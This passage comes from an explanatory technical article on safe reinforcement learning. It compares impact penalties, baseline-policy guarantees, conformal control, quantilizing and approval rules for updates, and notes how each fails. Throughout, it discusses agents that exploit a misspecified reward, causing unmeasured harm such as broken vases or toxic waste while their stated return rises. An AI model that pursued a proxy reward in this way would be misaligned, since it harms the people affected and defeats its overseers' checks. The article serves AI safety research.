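Engineers could get the same result for the safe route by measuring deviation from the state that route would have led to. Amodei and colleagues suggested something close to this in 2016. The second premise then has to cover only harm beyond what the reference itself causes. The bound is zero only if the program predicts that state exactly, because in a random environment the reference's actual run can deviate from a separate simulation of it.

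A fixed limit on deviation works similarly. Lindner and colleagues point out that λ can be read as a Lagrange multiplier, the value at which the penalised agent makes the same choice as one with a fixed limit. If the limit is b and the reference stays within it, the agent earns at least the reference's stated return and causes at most cb of harm. For b = 0.5, the shortfall is again at most 0.83. Unlike a λ that is too high, a generous limit can't make the robot stay in the depot.

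### How the premises fail

Trained agents don't maximise penalised return exactly. In one *SafeLife 1.0* task, even mild penalties almost stopped the agent from finding the exit, without making it any safer. An exact maximiser would give up reward only in return for less deviation. *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020) also reports that results depended strongly on the penalty's weight, and that agents with few side effects often hardly acted. If an agent comes within η of the best penalised return, the bound on its shortfall grows by only η, but nobody can measure η for a large neural network.

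The second premise fails when deviation doesn't reflect the amount of harm, as with the toxic waste from the chemical plant. If a harm of 5 came with a deviation of 0.01, c would be 500, and the bound for a reference with a deviation of 0.5 would be 250. A misdirected email may cause no measured deviation, in which case no value of c is large enough.

Naiff and Goel describe a more extreme case, in which an agent's ordinary actions might slightly unbalance the Earth and, over a billion years, shift the orbits of the planets. Killing everyone would be trivial in comparison if measured by the mass displaced. Such a measure makes both c and the reference's own deviation enormous.

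Benefits that the reward omits cause a smaller problem. If the robot on the safe route also checks on an elderly resident and the reward doesn't count this, an agent that stops the visits can fall short by as much as the bound plus the value of those visits.

The third premise requires an upper limit on c, even though nobody listed the harms involved. One number is easier to supply than a complete list, but a cautiously high limit loosens the bound. If the engineers assume that c is 20 and set λ to match, the bound rises to 10, which is as much as the robot would lose by never leaving the depot.

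### The methods side by side

| Method | What it bounds | Against what | What the engineers must know about the baseline | If the baseline is poor, unknown or out of date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test on logged data | Shortfall in stated return | A chosen number or the reference's logged return | Its performance, and the logging policy's action probabilities | Poor: a bad policy can pass. Unknown: estimated probabilities bias the weights. Out of date: errors can exceed δ. |
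| Copying the reference | Shortfall in stated return | The policy that produced the logs | Its action probabilities wherever data are scarce | Poor: the new policy inherits its faults. Unknown: the bound gains an error term. Out of date: the agent copies actions that no longer suit. |
| Small updates | Loss from one update, if the steps follow the theory | The previous policy | Its action probabilities and recent data from it | Poor: progress is slow. Unknown: rarely a problem, since the agent has just run it. Out of date: small losses can add up as the reference moves. |
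| Exploration budget | Loss of expected reward while learning | A fraction of the reference's reward | Its expected reward, and that the agent can return to it | Poor: the budget permits poor results. Unknown: the agent explores more cautiously. Out of date: the budget is too loose or too tight. |
| Likelihood cap | Any non-negative cost | k times the reference's cost | How to sample from it, and roughly how much harm it does | Poor: its harm can grow k-fold. Unknown: an imitation may take actions the original never would. Out of date: the harm multiplied by k may have grown. |
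| Conformal policy control | Average recorded loss | A limit α set by the user | That its own loss is below α | Poor: there is no safe starting point. Unknown: the weights are unreliable. Out of date: old records misstate the loss. |
| Divergence penalty on visited states | Shortfall in true return | The reference's true return | Which states it visits, and the correlation of the two rewards there | Poor: the guarantee is to match a poor policy. Unknown: the correlation describes an imitation. Out of date: the correlation may no longer hold. |
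| Impact penalty | Nothing by itself, but the true shortfall under the three premises | A baseline state | What would happen under the no-op or default policy | Poor: harm that would happen anyway costs nothing extra. Unknown: the program must predict it. Out of date: the prediction becomes less reliable. |

Some methods combine the two families. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) subtracts a penalty from each outcome for the rate of harm compared with a reference action, which engineers can specify or take from a baseline policy. Overman and Bayati's adjustable penalty also combines them, and its guarantee requires the default action to be safe.

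### When the logs don't show the reference policy

If engineers have to estimate the reference's action probabilities from the logs, the shortfall bound gains an extra term, which *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* gives as

2R/(1 − γ) · √( (3SA + 4 ln(1/δ′)) / 2N )

Here R is the largest possible reward, S and A are the numbers of states and actions, N is the number of logged trajectories, and δ′ controls the extra chance of error. No setting of the algorithm reduces this term. On the grid with 25 states and four actions, reducing it to 0.1 would take about 25 million trajectories (for γ = 0.95, R = 1 and δ′ = 0.05).

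The experiments were more encouraging. In the helicopter simulation with 3,000 logged moves, baseline bootstrapping beat the true reference in 93% of runs when it was given the exact probabilities, and in 58% when a neural network estimated them. With 10,000 moves, those figures rose to 99% and 97%.

Sometimes a policy other than the reference produced the logs. A robot's records may come from another job, so matching the policy that produced them would be pointless. *ARMOR* (2022) calls a guarantee "weak" if the reference must be the policy that produced the data, and "strong" if it can be any policy. *Adversarial Model for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Bhardwaj, Xie and colleagues, 2023) proves a strong guarantee. Its method maximises the worst-case gain over the reference, as Petrik and colleagues' does. It must be able to look up the reference's action in any state, and the models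 it considers must include the true one.

The example is a row of five cells. The agent starts in the middle and earns 0.1 at the left end and 1 at the right end. The logs contain only moves to the left, while the reference always moves right. In at least one model that fits the logs, moving right earns a high reward, so a policy that went left would do worse than the reference in that model. The safest choice is to copy the reference and move right, although the logs contain no information about that side.

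Bhardwaj and colleagues tested a neural-network version on 14 datasets from simulated robots, with reference policies that took actions missing from the data. It did clearly better than the reference on five datasets and no worse on the rest, though they used a lenient standard that counted overlapping confidence intervals as "no worse". The guarantee fails if training doesn't find a model in which the agent does badly enough relative to the reference.

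A strong guarantee still can't make up for a poor reference when the data are uninformative. Suppose the data don't show whether the door on a shortcut is locked. If the reference uses the corridor, the robot keeps to the corridor, because the shortcut does worse in the model with a locked door. If the reference uses the shortcut, the robot keeps to that instead, because the corridor does worse in the model with an open door. Bhardwaj and colleagues accept this consequence, arguing that the reference defines the learning goal and that the designer has to choose it deliberately.

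### When the reference goes out of date

A fixed policy's performance can change over time, as when a patient's response to insulin changes. Chandak, Jordan and colleagues (2020) tried to test policies under such conditions in *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs*. Assuming that the environment changes slowly was not enough, because with γ = 0.99 and rewards of up to 1, a total change of 0.001 in each action's transition probabilities can change performance by 9.9 from one episode to the next, out of a maximum of 100.

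This method instead assumes that each policy's performance follows a smooth curve over time. It uses importance weights to estimate how a policy would have done in each past episode, then fits a curve to the estimates and extends it into the future. It does this for both the candidate and the reference, because the reference's future performance is also unknown. The candidate passes only if the lower limit on its future performance is above the upper limit on the reference's.

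In a simulated recommendation system with a permitted error rate of 5%, an ordinary test led to a policy worse than the reference 19.8% of the time under the slowest drift and 11.9% under the fastest. The rate was lower under fast drift because the estimates were so noisy that the test rarely approved a new policy. The forecasting test had error rates between 4.7% and 6.6%. Its gains were larger than the ordinary test's when there was drift, but smaller when there was none. It does not protect against sudden changes, such as damage to a robot, or against drift that the agent itself causes.

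Replacing the reference after each approved update keeps it current but can let performance decline. If each update may lose 0.5, ten updates can lose 5 without any statistical error. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) studied this problem, which drug researchers call bio-creep, in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*. In one simulation, each update to a diagnostic program lowered one of two accuracy measures by 0.025 and raised the other by 0.0125, and the two measures switched roles with each update. Because each update was compared only with the latest version, every one was within the tolerance of 0.05, even though both measures fell by 0.0125 with every two updates.

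When updates were compared only with the first version, a much worse update could still pass once the program had improved. If the quality of the updates rose and fell in cycles, this rule did little better than approving everything. Feng and colleagues instead require an update to be acceptable against every version approved so far. They test these comparisons from the oldest version to the newest and stop at the first failure, so they can use the full error probability for each one. In the simulation, this kept the decline under control. The procedure assumes a stable patient population, so it addresses creep but not drift.

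Engineers who train language models face the same choice. *ARMOR* (2026), which shares only its name with the 2022 paper, reports that penalising distance from the original model during continued training led to rapid deterioration. It therefore uses the best model so far as the reference. This avoids an outdated reference, but performance could gradually decline as the reference changes unless new models are also compared with earlier ones.

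### Is it enough to match a harmful reference?

Suppose the reference policy always takes the shortcut, so its stated return is 11 and its true return is 6. A test on the stated return now rejects the safe route, while copying, capping and divergence penalties keep the robot on the shortcut. An impact penalty with λ = 2 makes the robot take the safe route and raises the true return by 4, because the penalty doesn't depend on the reference policy. The impact penalty has a similar weakness when doing nothing is harmful, as it is for a car on a winding road.

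The usual reply is that people choose a reference policy because they already accept the harm it does. Laidlaw and colleagues use the reference as their threshold for a related reason. If a new policy earns less true reward than the old one, its designers may be better off keeping the old one. This reply is good when the only decision is whether to replace one policy with another. For example, a hospital has to treat its patients somehow, and a new protocol that does no more harm than the old one leaves them no worse off.

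The reply is weaker when nobody has measured the harm, since people can't accept damage they haven't noticed. Whether they accept it may also depend on its scale. A robot that makes 50 trips a day and takes the shortcut on 2% of them breaks one vase a day. A hundred such robots would break a hundred vases a day, with no shortfall on any trip.

The policy people accepted may also differ from the one in the guarantee. In the example of Cohen and colleagues, they may have accepted the trusted driver rather than the driver's imitator. A likelihood cap changes the policy further. If the baseline causes a disaster in one decision in 10,000, a cap of k = 10 allows one in 1,000, and someone who accepts the first rate has not necessarily accepted the second. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilizing to picking a random apple from a large heap with one rotten apple, which is very likely to be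 safe, but warns that as the selection gets stronger, performance may seem to improve until the agent suddenly fails.
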